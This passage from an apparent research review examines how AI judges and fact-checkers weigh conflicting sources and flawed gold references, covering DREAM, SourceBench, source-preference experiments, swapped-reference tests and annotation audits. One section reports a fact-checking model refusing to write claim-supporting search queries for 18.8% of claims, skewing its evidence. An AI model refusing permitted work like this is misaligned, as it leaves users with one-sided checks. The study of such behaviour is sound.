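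Ben Avraham and colleagues leave some room for source quality, because their judge can label evidence "too weak" to settle a claim. Their description doesn't make clear whether the judge would use that label to discount a blog that contradicts a health agency.

A grader can develop a rule for handling conflicting sources without anyone writing it down. FactSearch rejects disputed claims, although Fang and Mackenzie mention no such rule in their description of the judge's prompt. They found this behaviour while investigating why FactSearch was less precise than FacTool, an older checker that uses Google results. On a test of 50 questions, FactSearch's precision for whole answers was 76.9% with GPT-4 as the judge, compared with 87.5% for FacTool. Manual analysis traced the difference to contradictory sources. They add that adjusting the prompt could change this behaviour, and a different judge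 model might also behave differently.

Rejecting a claim because the evidence is mixed can be sensible. In the paper's demonstration, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had claimed that vaccines are engineered to produce better immunity than natural infection. The judge read pages from the World Health Organization, academic papers and government health sites, found that the results varied with the disease and the vaccine, and rejected the claim as too sweeping. Mixed evidence refutes a claim that something is always true, but not a claim that takes one side of an open dispute, and a judge with only two labels has to treat both cases the same way.

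### A rating for every domain

DREAM also rates sources, separately from its factuality check. It collects every web address a report cites, reduces each to its root domain (nature.com, for example) and removes duplicates. A judge then scores each domain as a whole number from 1 to 10, based on its institutional backing, historical reliability and editorial standards.

- **9–10:** government agencies and top academic institutions
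- **7–8:** trustworthy sources such as established news organisations
- **4–6:** acceptable sources such as general commercial sites
- **1–3:** social media platforms and unverified blogs

The report's score is the average of these ratings divided by 10. Each domain counts once, so a report that cites a journal forty times and a blog once scores the same as one that does the reverse. Adding a source can also lower the score. A report that cites only an agency rated 10 scores 1.0. If it also cites a newspaper rated 8 that disputes the agency's figures, its score drops to 0.9, even though it is now more useful to a reader who wants to know about the dispute.

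The scale gives a reasonable first guess for a reader who knows nothing else about a site, but it is much less useful when authorities disagree. Two health agencies with opposite advice would both score 9 or 10. The published bands also don't distinguish between governments, although some governments' statistics are far more trustworthy than others', so the judge has to make that distinction from its parametric knowledge.

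Ben Avraham and colleagues had people assess the checklists and reasoning questions that DREAM generates, but they report no human check of the domain ratings. They did repeat the grading with three judge models on reports from three agents. The table gives the average domain scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 86.3 | 86.1 | 84.6 |
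| Smolagents Open Deep Research | 9.4 | 60.7 | 13.3 |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 0.0 | 6.2 | 0.0 |

The ranking of the agents stays the same on this measure, as the paper stresses, but the differences in absolute scores aren't all minor, as it also claims. One agent's score rises from 9.4 to 60.7 with DeepSeek as the judge. This probably has little to do with reputation. A report that cites even one domain scores at least 10, so an average of 9.4 means that some reports scored zero, most likely because the judge found no citations in them. DeepSeek may have recognised more references in the same reports, since the agent's score for citation integrity also rose, from 2.5 to 6.0. The LangChain reports cite sources regularly, and the three judges' scores for them differ by less than two points. This suggests that models from different developers rank sources in broadly similar ways, although similar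 averages could hide disagreements about individual sites.

DREAM's own test material illustrates why the domain scores can't replace checking claims. Ben Avraham and colleagues collected 15 pairs of statements, one true and one false, each with a web page that supports it. Some of the pages supporting false statements are on the domains of the US National Institutes of Health, *Time* magazine and Southern Methodist University. As the researchers replaced more of the true statements with false ones, DREAM's factuality score fell almost in proportion. The score from a rival benchmark, which only compares claims with their cited pages, stayed near 100%. This is strong evidence that independent searching catches falsehoods that citation checks miss.

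It is weaker evidence about disputes, because most of the pairs concern settled questions such as the shape of the Earth or the moon landings. A few are less clear-cut. One "false" statement is that widespread adoption of electric cars may increase emissions because of battery mining and refining, which is hard to refute because of the "may". Another, from a 2019 study, is that about 46% of bitcoin transactions involve illegal activity. The paired "true" statement, from the cryptocurrency analysis company Chainalysis, is that illicit activity accounts for less than 1% of total cryptocurrency transaction volume. Ben Avraham and colleagues treat the study as outdated, but both figures could be true, since the first is a share of bitcoin transactions and the second a share of volume across all cryptocurrencies. DREAM's domain scale would also normally place a commercial site below an academic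 one, the opposite of the order chosen here.

DREAM's checklist of essential facts also depends on a choice of sources. An agent searches the web and turns what it finds into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a report on TikTok's legal status in the US gives 23 January 2026 as the deadline for a sale. On 20 fast-changing topics, reports that used current information scored 79.4 on average, those restricted to information from before January 2025 scored 44.8, and those restricted to information from before January 2024 scored 22.3. The rival benchmark's comprehensiveness scores for the same three groups were 50.0, 50.0 and 44.8, so DREAM is clearly better at detecting stale reports. But the checklist is also a gold reference, and Ben Avraham and colleagues don't say which page the agent should believe if two pages disagree.

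### Eight measures of a good page

In *SourceBench*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) grade the pages that an AI system cites rather than its answer. They sent 100 questions to 12 search engines and AI systems and had a judge score 3,996 cited or retrieved pages from 1 to 5 on eight measures.

| Measure | What earns a 5 |
|---|---|
| Relevance | Answers the question directly, with no further searching needed |
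| Factual accuracy | Cites primary sources from government, universities or science |
| Objectivity | Clinical or academic tone, with several viewpoints |
| Freshness | A date or update within the last 6 to 12 months |
| Author accountability | A named author with credentials that a reader can verify |
| Ownership transparency | Address, phone number and clear leadership or funding |
| Domain authority | Government, university, major news outlet or long-established brand |
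| Layout | No intrusive advertising |

This account of source quality is richer than a single domain score, and a careful reader would check several of the same things. The domain authority measure is cruder, because the judge's guidance gives an automatic 5 to any .gov or .edu site. Those endings belong mostly to American institutions, so read literally, the guidance gives a US agency full marks but requires the judge to assess a foreign ministry on its merits. Jin and colleagues base the domain authority measure on Google's published guidelines for the people who rate its search results.

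The judge scores "factual accuracy" from the question and the page's address, text and text length, without checking facts against other documents. A page earns a 5 if it cites primary sources and a 4 if it agrees with the consensus and cites secondary sources such as news. The judge has to know the consensus already. Two pages that contradict each other could both earn a 5 if each cites a government body or a scientific paper, and the scheme has no rule for choosing between them.

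DREAM and SourceBench treat news organisations differently. DREAM rates an established news outlet at 7 or 8, below government agencies. SourceBench gives a major outlet the same 5 for domain authority as a government source, but it gives pages that cite news less credit for accuracy than pages that cite government or science. Both designs are plausible, but neither paper presents evidence that its ordering predicts which source is right when news and government sources disagree.

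Jin and colleagues give each of the three content measures 1.5 times the weight of each of the other five in the overall score. Content still makes up only 4.5/9.5, or about 47%, of the total, so authorship, ownership, reputation, date and layout together count for slightly more. The three accountability measures also tend to rise and fall together, so an established institution is credited several times for much the same thing.

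In a small human check of the judge, two graduate students graded 45 pages while the researchers refined the measures. The paper's table shows that the judge's scores differed from the students' by an average of 0.91 points for freshness, 0.56 for relevance, 0.54 for ownership and 0.41 for domain authority, although Jin and colleagues say the scores stay within half a point on every measure. The researchers also used the same 45 pages to choose the examples in the judge's prompt, so the reported errors may be lower than on new pages. One author works for Gensee, whose search tool came third of the 12 systems.

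Systems with high source scores didn't reliably acknowledge that a question was disputed. On DebateQA, a set of debatable questions, GPT-5 had the best overall source score, 89.1, but scored only 0.38 for recognising that a question is disputed. Gemini 3 Flash, with a source score of 79.0, scored 0.72. On HotpotQA, which has fixed answers, the sources' factual accuracy correlated strongly with correct answers, while author accountability correlated negatively. These comparisons cover only nine systems, so one unusual system could produce much of the pattern.

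### Written rules and open choices

A design paper can show that a rule exists or that the designers left a decision to the judge. To find out how the judge makes that decision, researchers have to keep the claim fixed and change the source. The table lists the written rules and the decisions left open.

| Grader | Evidence | When sources disagree | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (Nakano and colleagues) | Pages quoted from Bing results, without Reddit or Quora | The labeler decides | How much trust in a source should affect the overall preference |
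| FActScore (Min and colleagues) | Wikipedia | Assumes that this doesn't happen | How to score debatable facts |
| VeriScore (Song and colleagues) | Up to ten Google results | Unsupported | Which pages Google ranks highest |
| FactSearch (Fang and Mackenzie) | Snippets from five search engines | Usually not factual, a pattern found in testing | How the judge weighs one source against another |
| DREAM, factuality (Ben Avraham and colleagues) | Web results for neutral queries | Half a point | When evidence is too weak to count |
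| DREAM, domain rating (Ben Avraham and colleagues) | Domains that the report cites | No rule, since each domain gets its own rating | How to rank government agencies against each other |
| SourceBench (Jin and colleagues) | Each page on its own | No rule | What the consensus is, and how to treat official sites outside the US |

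## Experiments on how AI judges weigh sources and references

A model might favor a health agency's claim over a blog's because of the source, because the claim was in its training data, or because the agency's page is better written. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, ruled out the last two explanations by inventing both the facts and the sources. They tested 13 open-weight models from four developers. The models answered questions rather than grading answers, so the results show which sources the models favor when answering. The same models might behave differently under grading instructions.

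### Invented facts from invented sources

In each test, the model reads two tables about the same fictional person, building or event. The tables differ in one detail, such as a birth date or the location of a headquarters, and both versions are equally plausible. One table might come from the civil registry of an invented town and the other from an invented social media user. The model must pick one of the two values. Schuster and colleagues built 7,440 such pairs and recorded the probability the model gave each value.

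Their preference measure compares this probability with and without the source names:

preference for source x over source y = P(x's value, with sources named) − P(x's value, with no sources named).

Suppose a model gives one value 55% when neither table has a source, and 70% when that value comes from a government agency and the other from a social media user. The preference for the agency is the difference, 15 percentage points, which excludes any preference for the value itself. Many models also favour a table because of its position, so the researchers ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

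All 13 models gave more weight to a table with a named source than to one without, even when the source was a random individual. Overall, they ranked government sources first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Agreement between the rankings was 0.74 on Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1, and 11 of the 13 models placed both government sources and newspapers above both individuals and social media users. Every model also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. Age, gender and academic titles made little difference.

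This order is close to the one in DREAM's domain scale, so a judge given no source ranking may apply a fairly conventional one. Agreement between models doesn't show that the order is right, because the models probably learned it from much of the same text. Schuster and colleagues take no position on which order a model should have. They consider trust in institutions generally good, but note that lobbyists can capture institutions and that marginalised individuals are sometimes more credible than the official view.

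Asking a model which sources it trusts is an unreliable way to find out. The researchers also asked each model directly which of two sources was more credible, making 195 comparisons across models and source types. In 139 of them, the stated preference matched the direction of the model's behaviour and was significantly stronger. In 38, about one in five, a significant preference reversed between the model's behaviour and its stated answer.

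Nothing in the prompt could settle these disputes, so the best response would have been to decline. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models rarely used it. Without source names, the average probability for that option ranged from 0.2% for two of the OLMo-2 models to 59.4% for Qwen2.5-32B. Eleven of the 13 models still ranked the sources in the same order.

### Repetition

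Schuster and colleagues tested whether the number of sources can outweigh their authority by setting one government source against social media users in three arrangements. The table gives the average change in preference compared with a single user against the government source.

| What the model reads on the users' side | Average change, in points |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 |
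| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 |
| One table that names two users as its source | 6.2 |

In the first two arrangements, every model switched to the social media version. In the third, the models stayed with the government version. The statistical model of truth discovery gives a claim more weight when a second independent source supports it, but not when the first source repeats it. The AI models did nearly the reverse. Adding a second source without repeating the text moved them by 6 points, while repeating the text without adding a source moved them by 30. A careful reader might discount identical tables from two users as probable copies, but nothing justifies a 30-point change when one user posts the same table twice.

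People make a similar mistake, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) traces it to a 1977 experiment in which college students rated 60 statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. The students rated repeated statements as more valid than new ones, whether they were true or false. The usual explanation is that people find familiar sentences easier to process and take this ease as a sign of truth. It is unclear whether anything similar happens inside a language model. The paper's title describes the effects it found in simulated social media as model-dependent.

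*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) gave models up to ten documents that all contradicted their initial answer. With only one or two documents, Llama-3.1-70B changed its answer only when given distinct evidence. With more documents, paraphrases of the same evidence changed more answers than distinct evidence did. Because copies on the web are often reworded, deleting exact duplicates from the search results would not be enough to protect a grader. The risk seems greatest for designs like VeriScore, which search for each claim's exact wording.

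Schuster and colleagues first tried telling the models to assess the credibility of the sources and ignore simple repetition. This helped, but in most cases it didn't restore the original order. They then trained a copy of one small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same probabilities with repeated tables as the untouched original gives without them. The training minimised

L = 0.2 × D(original, copy; no repetition) + 0.8 × D(original without repetition, copy with repetition),

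where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term keeps the copy close to the original on ordinary prompts, and the second penalises it for reacting to repetition. Training used newspapers and individuals as sources, and the test used governments and social media users.

Together with a prompt about credibility, the training reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55, when a government source faced an unattributed table. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government in that comparison (21.5 points out of 29.6). When the government faced social media users, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%, from 33.2 points to 7.2, but the preference for the government nearly tripled, from 3.4 points to 9.1. The training aims to preserve the model's existing ranking of sources, so it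 would preserve a bad ranking too. Schuster and colleagues tested the training and prompt only on Gemma-3-4B, with the same artificial tables.

### When the reference contradicts the judge

A judge's parametric knowledge can conflict with the gold reference it compares answers with, even though it has no conflicting documents to weigh. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) created such conflicts by replacing correct references with wrong ones. They tested 13 judges on questions from the NQ-Open, PopQA, SciQ and FreshQA datasets.

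One question is who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup, and the original reference is Gianluigi Buffon. A "random swap" replaces his name with another person's from the same dataset, such as Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. A "plausible swap" uses a believable mistake, such as the German goalkeeper Jens Lehmann. The researchers kept only plausible swaps that none of the 13 judges believed. They also had a model write two full-sentence answers, one matching the original reference and one matching the replacement, and paired each answer with each reference, which gives four pairings.

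| | Answer says Buffon | Answer says Lehmann |
|---|---|---|
| Reference says Buffon | Accept | Reject |
| Reference says Lehmann | Reject | Accept |

The judge is asked to compare the answer with the reference, so the verdicts in the table are correct even when the reference is false. The accuracy gap is the judge's accuracy across the top row minus its accuracy across the bottom row. A judge that always follows the reference has a gap of zero.

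On SciQ, a set of science questions, randomly swapping the references reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%, but GPT-5's only from 97.6% to 95.3%. GPT-4o rejected 86.0% of the answers that matched the false reference and 85.5% of the true answers that contradicted it, which suggests it wasn't guessing. It mostly seemed to require an answer to agree with both the reference and its own knowledge, which no answer could do.

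Other judges reached low scores in a different way. The table shows the percentage of answers each judge accepted on SciQ after a random swap.

| Judge | False answer that matches the reference | True answer that contradicts it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 8.2 | +90.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1 | 18.8 | +13.3 |
| GPT-4o | 14.0 | 14.5 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 30.3 | 57.9 | −27.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 47.1 | 76.9 | −29.8 |

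If the reward is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, the last column is the false answer's average advantage in reward, multiplied by 100. It equals twice the judge's accuracy with swapped references, minus 100, so an accuracy of 50% means that the judge favours neither answer. Lee and colleagues didn't train any model with these rewards, but based on their figures, training on these questions with GPT-4o as the judge would barely move a model in either direction, while Qwen-2.5-72B would move it towards the true answers. GPT-5, the most accurate judge in the test, would move it most strongly towards the false ones.

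Random swaps exaggerate the problem, because few datasets would list a random person as the winner of a goalkeeping award. With plausible swaps, GPT-4o's gap on SciQ was 22.0 points instead of 48.7, and Llama-3.3-70B's was 13.2 instead of 59.8. On FreshQA, GPT-4o accepted 79.9% of the false answers that matched a plausible false reference. Most mistakes in real gold references are probably plausible. Each side's answer to a contested question is plausible too. The results for plausible swaps are therefore the better guide to ordinary grading, and they suggest that most judges usually follow a wrong reference if it sounds reasonable.

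Lee and colleagues argue that the judges' beliefs cause the failures. To test this, they took questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the original reference and made the judge's answer the new reference. The gap in accuracy between the two references nearly vanished. This suggests the judges understood the grading task and could handle an altered reference when it matched their own answers.

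The result also suggests that disagreement alone was not enough to make a judge override the reference. In these cases the original reference contradicted the judge's own answer, yet the judges applied it about as accurately as they applied their own. The judge may have recognised the dataset's answer when it saw it, or may have had little confidence in its own. In one example, GPT-4o answered "secularism" where the reference was "separationism", a distinction few people would insist on.

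Two other comparisons support the idea that firmly held beliefs matter most. The gap was larger when the replacement was a celebrity, such as Dwayne Johnson as the star of *The Elephant Man*, than when it was an obscure person. It was also larger on facts that never change than on fast-changing ones. The second pattern is awkward for developers, because judges follow the reference most readily on fast-changing facts, where a stored reference goes out of date soonest.

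### What newer judges might do

Lee and colleagues write that all judges show substantial drops and that the problem persists as models grow. Their results support the second claim, since larger versions of the same model sometimes did worse. But GPT-5's largest drop across the eight combinations of dataset and swap type was 2.8 points, which is hard to call substantial.

Training a model to reason at length before answering may be part of the explanation. On SciQ with random swaps, Qwen-3-30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3%, while its reasoning version fell from 99.0% to 85.2%. The smaller Qwen-3-4B gained little from reasoning, and its reasoning version still fell to 58.3%. On SciQ, asking GPT-4o to explain its verdict first widened the gap from 48.7 to 66.2 points with random swaps but narrowed it with plausible ones. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which this prompt had turned a correct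 verdict into a wrong one after a random swap. In all 50, GPT-4o relied on its own knowledge instead of the reference. One reference named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and GPT-4o rejected the matching answer because the enemy should be Shere Khan.

Directly instructing GPT-4o to use only the reference reduced its gap on SciQ to 34.1 points. A developer who needs a judge to follow the reference would do better to change the judge than the prompt.

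GPT-5 dates from August 2025. If later judges behave like it, the main concern shifts from judges ignoring references to judges applying whatever the references contain. But one model is thin evidence for a trend, and *Task Matters* (2025) suggests the opposite, that newer models may be more biased towards their own knowledge when they grade. In a check on 50 examples, it found that GPT-4o had this bias. It also reports that GPT-5.2 showed the steepest decline on a measure of parametric knowledge under conflict. However, that decline did not come from a grading test, and it could also mean that the supplied text pulled the model away from what it knew. The swapped-reference test deserves more weight here because it is closer to a grader's job.

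### When the evidence contains the answer

A judge that follows its evidence will look very accurate if the evidence and the correct answers come from the same source. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the US fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six labels, from "True" to "Pants on fire", or say that they lacked information. Some models had web search. In a separate condition, the researchers gave the models summaries of PolitiFact articles from a database they had built.

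The table gives macro F1 scores. For each label, F1 combines how often the model is right when it uses the label and the share of claims with that label that it finds. Macro F1 is the average over the six labels, and a perfect score is 1.

| Evidence | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Web search | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Six PolitiFact summaries | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Web search and six summaries | 0.92 | 0.81 |

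Across all models and settings, the summaries raised the score by 233% on average. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models are limited mainly by their access to the right information, not by how they reason about it. They recommend curated evidence as the most dependable basis for automated fact-checking.

The set-up can't support a conclusion that broad. Each summary ends with PolitiFact's verdict on the claim, which is also the label the model is graded against. When the prompt contained six summaries, one of them covered the claim being tested 98% of the time. A model could score almost perfectly by finding that summary and copying its verdict, without assessing any evidence. DeVerna and colleagues explain that they included the verdict to guide the model to the reasoning behind it, and they define the task as reproducing the labels of professional fact-checkers.

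The paper doesn't report a version of the test without the verdicts, without the matching article, or with labels from a different fact-checker, any of which would help separate copying from judgement. The web search results have a milder form of the same problem. Without summaries, the two GPT search models linked to the matching PolitiFact article in 44% and 46% of their answers, so part of the gain from searching may also have come from looking up the verdict.

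With nine summaries, GPT-4o's prompt contained the matching article for 98% of claims, but the model gave PolitiFact's label for only 86%. So for at least 12% of claims, the model gave another label or declined to give one even though the verdict was in its prompt. With search and six summaries, GPT-4o gave PolitiFact's label to at least 93% of the claims under each of the other five ratings, but to only 64% of those rated "Pants on fire". The study's instructions distinguish that label from "False" only by whether the claim is ridiculous, so much of the remaining error may have nothing to do with facts.

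GPT-4o mini also scored lower with both web search and the summaries than with the summaries alone (0.81 versus 0.89). The search version is a separate model, so the cause is unclear. But when PolitiFact supplies the labels, a model loses points if it finds good evidence against a PolitiFact verdict and changes its answer.

This would hardly matter for many claims. PolitiFact rates as false the claim that all McDonald's fries come from potatoes grown on Bill Gates's farmland, and any competent source would agree. It matters more for a claim like Mike Pence's that US abortion law is closer to China's and North Korea's than to Western Europe's. PolitiFact rated this "Mostly False", a label for claims that contain some truth but ignore critical facts. Deciding which facts are critical takes judgment, and the test treats PolitiFact's judgment as the truth.

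The study supports a narrower conclusion, that a capable model can usually find and report the verdict when a trusted organisation has already checked a claim. This is useful because false claims often recur. The study doesn't show that curated evidence helps a model judge a new claim, and it can't show whether PolitiFact's verdicts were right.

### Slanted searches and refusals

Evidence can also become one-sided before a judge sees it. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) studied HerO, a fact-checking system that first has a language model write imaginary fact-checking articles about a claim. It then searches a fixed store of evidence for text that resembles these articles, turns what it finds into questions and answers, and gives a verdict. Using the small model Llama 3.1 8B, they ran 500 claims through the system three times, each time asking for a different kind of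 article: one that supported the claim, one that refuted it, or one that gave a balanced view.

The slant changed the evidence considerably. Of all the documents found in the supporting or refuting runs, 42% were found in both. Bakke and Heggelund describe about half the evidence as unique to each perspective, which slightly overstates the difference. If the two lists are equally long, a 42% overlap means that each shares about 59% of its documents with the other (2 × 0.42/1.42), so about 41% of each list is unique.

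The verdicts changed much less. Compared with the normal system, supporting articles raised the share of claims labelled "Supported" by 4 percentage points and lowered the share labelled "Refuted" by the same amount. The other two versions changed each label's share by at most 0.8 points. Bakke and Heggelund see this as a sign that the final stage is robust, perhaps because it relies on a few key pieces of evidence or because the different documents contain much the same information.

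That is encouraging, but individual verdicts can change in ways that cancel out in the totals. In a case detailed in the paper, about the US politician Matt Gaetz and a hospice fraud settlement, the supporting run ended in "Conflicting Evidence", the refuting and balanced runs in "Refuted", and the normal system in "Not Enough Evidence". All the runs also searched the same store, so the experiment tests the effect of a slanted query. A slanted corpus could have a larger effect.

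More surprisingly, the model refused at least once to write supporting articles for 94 of the 500 claims (18.8%), but refused to write refuting articles for only two (0.4%). It wouldn't write in support of the claim that 5G causes COVID-19, for example. The system uses these articles only as search queries, so a refusal makes it search less thoroughly for evidence on one side. This could also happen with a claim that sounds harmful but is true. The bias probably comes from safety training, so a developer who reviewed only the list of approved sources wouldn't notice it.

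### To obey or to override

These experiments leave developers to choose between a judge that follows its reference, and so passes on the view of whoever wrote it, and one that overrides the reference with its own view. GPT-5 followed its reference on answers that it could have recognised as false. Replacing the reference with search doesn't avoid the choice, because the judge then needs a source ranking, and the models in *Whose Facts Win?* already had one.

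In principle, the better policy depends on who is more often right. Suppose the reference is correct on a share r of questions and the judge's own belief on a share b, their errors are independent, and one of the two is right whenever they disagree. The probability that the reference is right in a disagreement is then

r(1 − b) / [r(1 − b) + b(1 − r)].

If the reference is right 95% of the time (r) and the judge alone is right 80% of the time (b), the reference is right in 83% of their disagreements, so the judge should follow it. If a better judge raises b to 97%, the reference is right in only 37% of disagreements, and following it adds more errors than it fixes. The judge should follow the reference when r is larger than b, but this requires estimates of both for the kind of question in dispute, because a judge can be better than the annotators on chemistry and worse on last month's election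 results. The calculation can't settle questions that depend on values.

On SciQ, GPT-4o mostly rejected both answers. If every answer gets 0, the question has no effect on training, so the error does no harm. But rejecting both answers also discards the questions on which the reference was right and the judge was wrong, and it leaves no sign that anything needs checking.

A practical reason to prefer obedience is that anyone with access to a gold reference can read it, trace it to a source and correct it. A judge's own beliefs aren't written down, and they can change when the developer switches models. A developer could use an obedient judge, have a second model record every case in which it disagrees with the reference, and send those cases to a person. The advantage mostly disappears if the references are secret or nobody reads the record.

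## Audits of gold reference answers

Auditors check gold references by giving the same items to new annotators or running a new search, then counting how many stored answers the new results support. The unsupported answers tend to include both plain errors, which anyone can correct by looking up the facts, and answers that take one side of a contested question. Many audits report a single error rate for both, so their examples are often the best guide to which kind is more common.

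### Disagreement settled without notice

Often two people label each item in a dataset, and when their labels differ, some rule decides which one becomes the gold label. Few datasets keep the rejected label. *Same Output, Different Gold* (Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji, 2026) uses a record that does, covering 24,939 customer-service texts in six languages in which annotators marked personal data such as names and phone numbers. Two labels become one gold label by the same steps here as in question answering, though the tasks differ.

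The two annotators marked 59.1% of the texts identically. Disagreements were supposed to trigger a third annotation pass, but the pipeline often skipped it. When the pass was skipped, the gold reference kept the first annotator's version in 98.7% of cases. This affected 10.6% of all texts, or about a quarter of the disagreements. Kulshreshtha and colleagues call keeping the first version an implementation default that no released description of the benchmark mentions.

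When a disagreement got a third pass, the gold matched the second annotator slightly more often than the first (42.3% versus 38.5%). The overall lean towards the first annotator therefore came entirely from the skipped cases. Experts also re-annotated a sample of 2,628 texts from scratch. Their version matched each annotator on 70.5% of the sample, while the released gold matched the first on 83.4% and the second on 76.1%.

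To measure how this affects scores, Kulshreshtha and colleagues graded each annotator's labels against both references, as if the labels were an AI system's output. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

| Reference | First annotator | Second annotator | First annotator's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipped gold | 91.62 | 88.79 | +2.83 |
| Experts' version | 86.67 | 86.79 | −0.12 |

Changing the reference removed the first annotator's lead, a shift of 2.95 points (95% confidence interval 1.97 to 3.87). In Hindi, a lead of 3.97 points became a deficit of 1.30, though that deficit could be due to chance.

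This result is partly circular, because the shipped gold is largely a copy of the labels it was used to grade. On the 135 texts where the gold copied neither annotator, the shift was 0.10 points, but the interval, from −2.81 to 2.94, is too wide to rule out a shift of more than two points in either direction. The researchers had no AI outputs to score. A model would gain from this gold only to the extent that its labeling habits resemble the first annotator's.

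Most of the disagreements were about conventions. When both annotators marked exactly the same stretch of text, they gave it the same type 96.7% of the time. They disagreed about, for example, whether a title is part of a name or a country code is part of a phone number. Neither choice is a factual error, but a scoring rule that requires exact boundaries counts one of them as a mistake. The pipeline also hid some disagreement by merging 25 types of personal data into 17. An earlier internal analysis had found that annotators confused two of the merged types, and the merge made them appear to agree.

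On a contested question, the same default would store one person's side of the dispute. Whether this creates a consistent slant depends on who labels first. The record doesn't identify individuals, so "the first annotator" may be many people. Suppose 70% of the annotators hold view X, 30% hold view Y, and the order is random. Keeping the first label then stores X on 70% of such questions, matching the mix of views in the pool. A majority vote of three annotators stores X on 78.4% (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so it favours the majority view more strongly, even though it seems more careful. Two randomly chosen annotators would disagree on 42% of these questions, but the finished file wouldn't show that disagreement under either rule.

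Kulshreshtha and colleagues suggest counting how often the gold labels exactly match each annotator's labels. This test requires the discarded labels but no new annotation.

### Clear errors and debatable answers

The gold answers in *HakemBench* (2026) differed from one human's answers on 3 of 53 objective questions (6%) and on 39 of 90 subjective ones (43%). More disagreement on subjective questions is expected, and the gap is much too large to be chance. But with only one annotator, we can't tell whose answers are unusual. On the subjective questions, the gold answers may take minority positions, the annotator may, or any two people might disagree about as often. With a second annotator, the researchers could have checked whether the gold answers differed from the humans' answers more than the humans' answers differed from each other.

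Scales, Schärli and Bousquet (2025) of Google DeepMind separated errors from disputes more directly. In *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT*, they re-audited 100 questions whose answers are lists of books or films. The questions had been generated automatically from Wikipedia category names and then vetted by people. The researchers checked every answer in the original gold lists, and every answer proposed by the systems they were testing, against Wikipedia and other sources such as the film database IMDb. They classed each answer as a clear match, a clear mismatch, or debatable, meaning that there were good arguments on both sides.

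The audit's published list marks 26 of the original gold answers, across 21 questions, as clear mismatches. It marks another 39 answers, across 27 questions, as debatable, including some that only the tested systems had proposed. For seven questions, every original gold answer was wrong and the audit found no correct replacement.

Some of the original gold answers were clearly wrong. They listed *Undercover with the KKK* as an NBC film set in outer space and *Anchorman*, a comedy about a newsreader, as a fantasy film. Others are debatable, such as *Madame Bovary* as a book about social psychology and *Spartacus* as a propaganda film. These depend on how broadly a reader interprets the category, so a second search wouldn't settle them.

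Scales and colleagues then removed the debatable answers from both the gold set and the systems' answers before scoring, so that including one didn't affect a system's score. This method is simple, but someone has to decide which answers are debatable, and here the researchers did so themselves while looking at their own systems' answers. They could also find an answer missing from the gold set only if at least one of those systems had produced it.

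Scales and colleagues estimate that in a third or more of the apparent errors in the original experiments, the gold answer was wrong or debatable. On the original study's main measure, one baseline system's failure rate fell from 65% to 45% and another's from 72% to 50%, a relative reduction of about 31% in each case. Some of this reduction may have another cause, because they also merged passages from the same Wikipedia page to make the documents easier to follow.

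### Correct answers missing from the list

A reference list that contains only true answers can still produce wrong grades, because a correct answer that isn't on it scores zero. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had an AI judge grade 624 answers to short factual questions using only the reference lists, then compared its verdicts with human ones. The judge accepted 5 wrong answers and rejected 66 correct ones, mostly where the references were incomplete.

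Feng and colleagues found the same pattern in EVOUNA, a public collection of answers from five AI systems. EVOUNA marks each answer correct or incorrect by whether it agrees with the references. They sampled 998 answers, and two people checked 400 of them by looking up the facts without seeing the references. By their weighted estimate, about 30% of the answers marked incorrect were factually correct, while only about 4% of those marked correct were wrong. A match with the reference is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong.

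The 30% figure is partly a matter of judgement. The annotators were volunteers who knew the researchers. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement), was 0.85 on randomly chosen answers but only 0.50 on answers where the automated graders had disagreed.

The missing answers in the paper's examples are mostly ordinary facts, not matters of opinion. One question asks for Ohio's largest city, and the grader rejected "Columbus" because the outdated list still gave Cleveland. Another asks where in Australia the comic character Dame Edna Everage comes from, and "Melbourne" scored zero because the list gave a more specific answer, the Melbourne suburb of Moonee Ponds.

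The same mechanism would still work against minority views on contested questions. Suppose a list contains every answer given by n independent annotators, and a share p of informed people hold a particular view. The probability that the list omits that view is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

With three annotators, a list has a 6.4% chance of omitting a view held by 60% of informed people and a 51.2% chance of omitting one held by 20%. With ten annotators, the chance of omitting the 20% view is still 10.7%. This can happen even if nobody objects to the minority view. With three annotators, a model that gives that view loses reward on about half the questions, so training would teach it to give the majority's answer. This is an inference from how lists are built, because the audit by Feng and colleagues covers factual trivia and doesn't measure omitted viewpoints.

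An AI judge's own knowledge only partly makes up for gaps in the reference answers. Feng and colleagues examined 26 answers that EVOUNA marked incorrect but their annotators had found correct. AI judges that saw only the references gave these answers average scores between 0.29 and 0.34 out of 1, while judges that saw retrieved facts gave them between 0.65 and 0.78.

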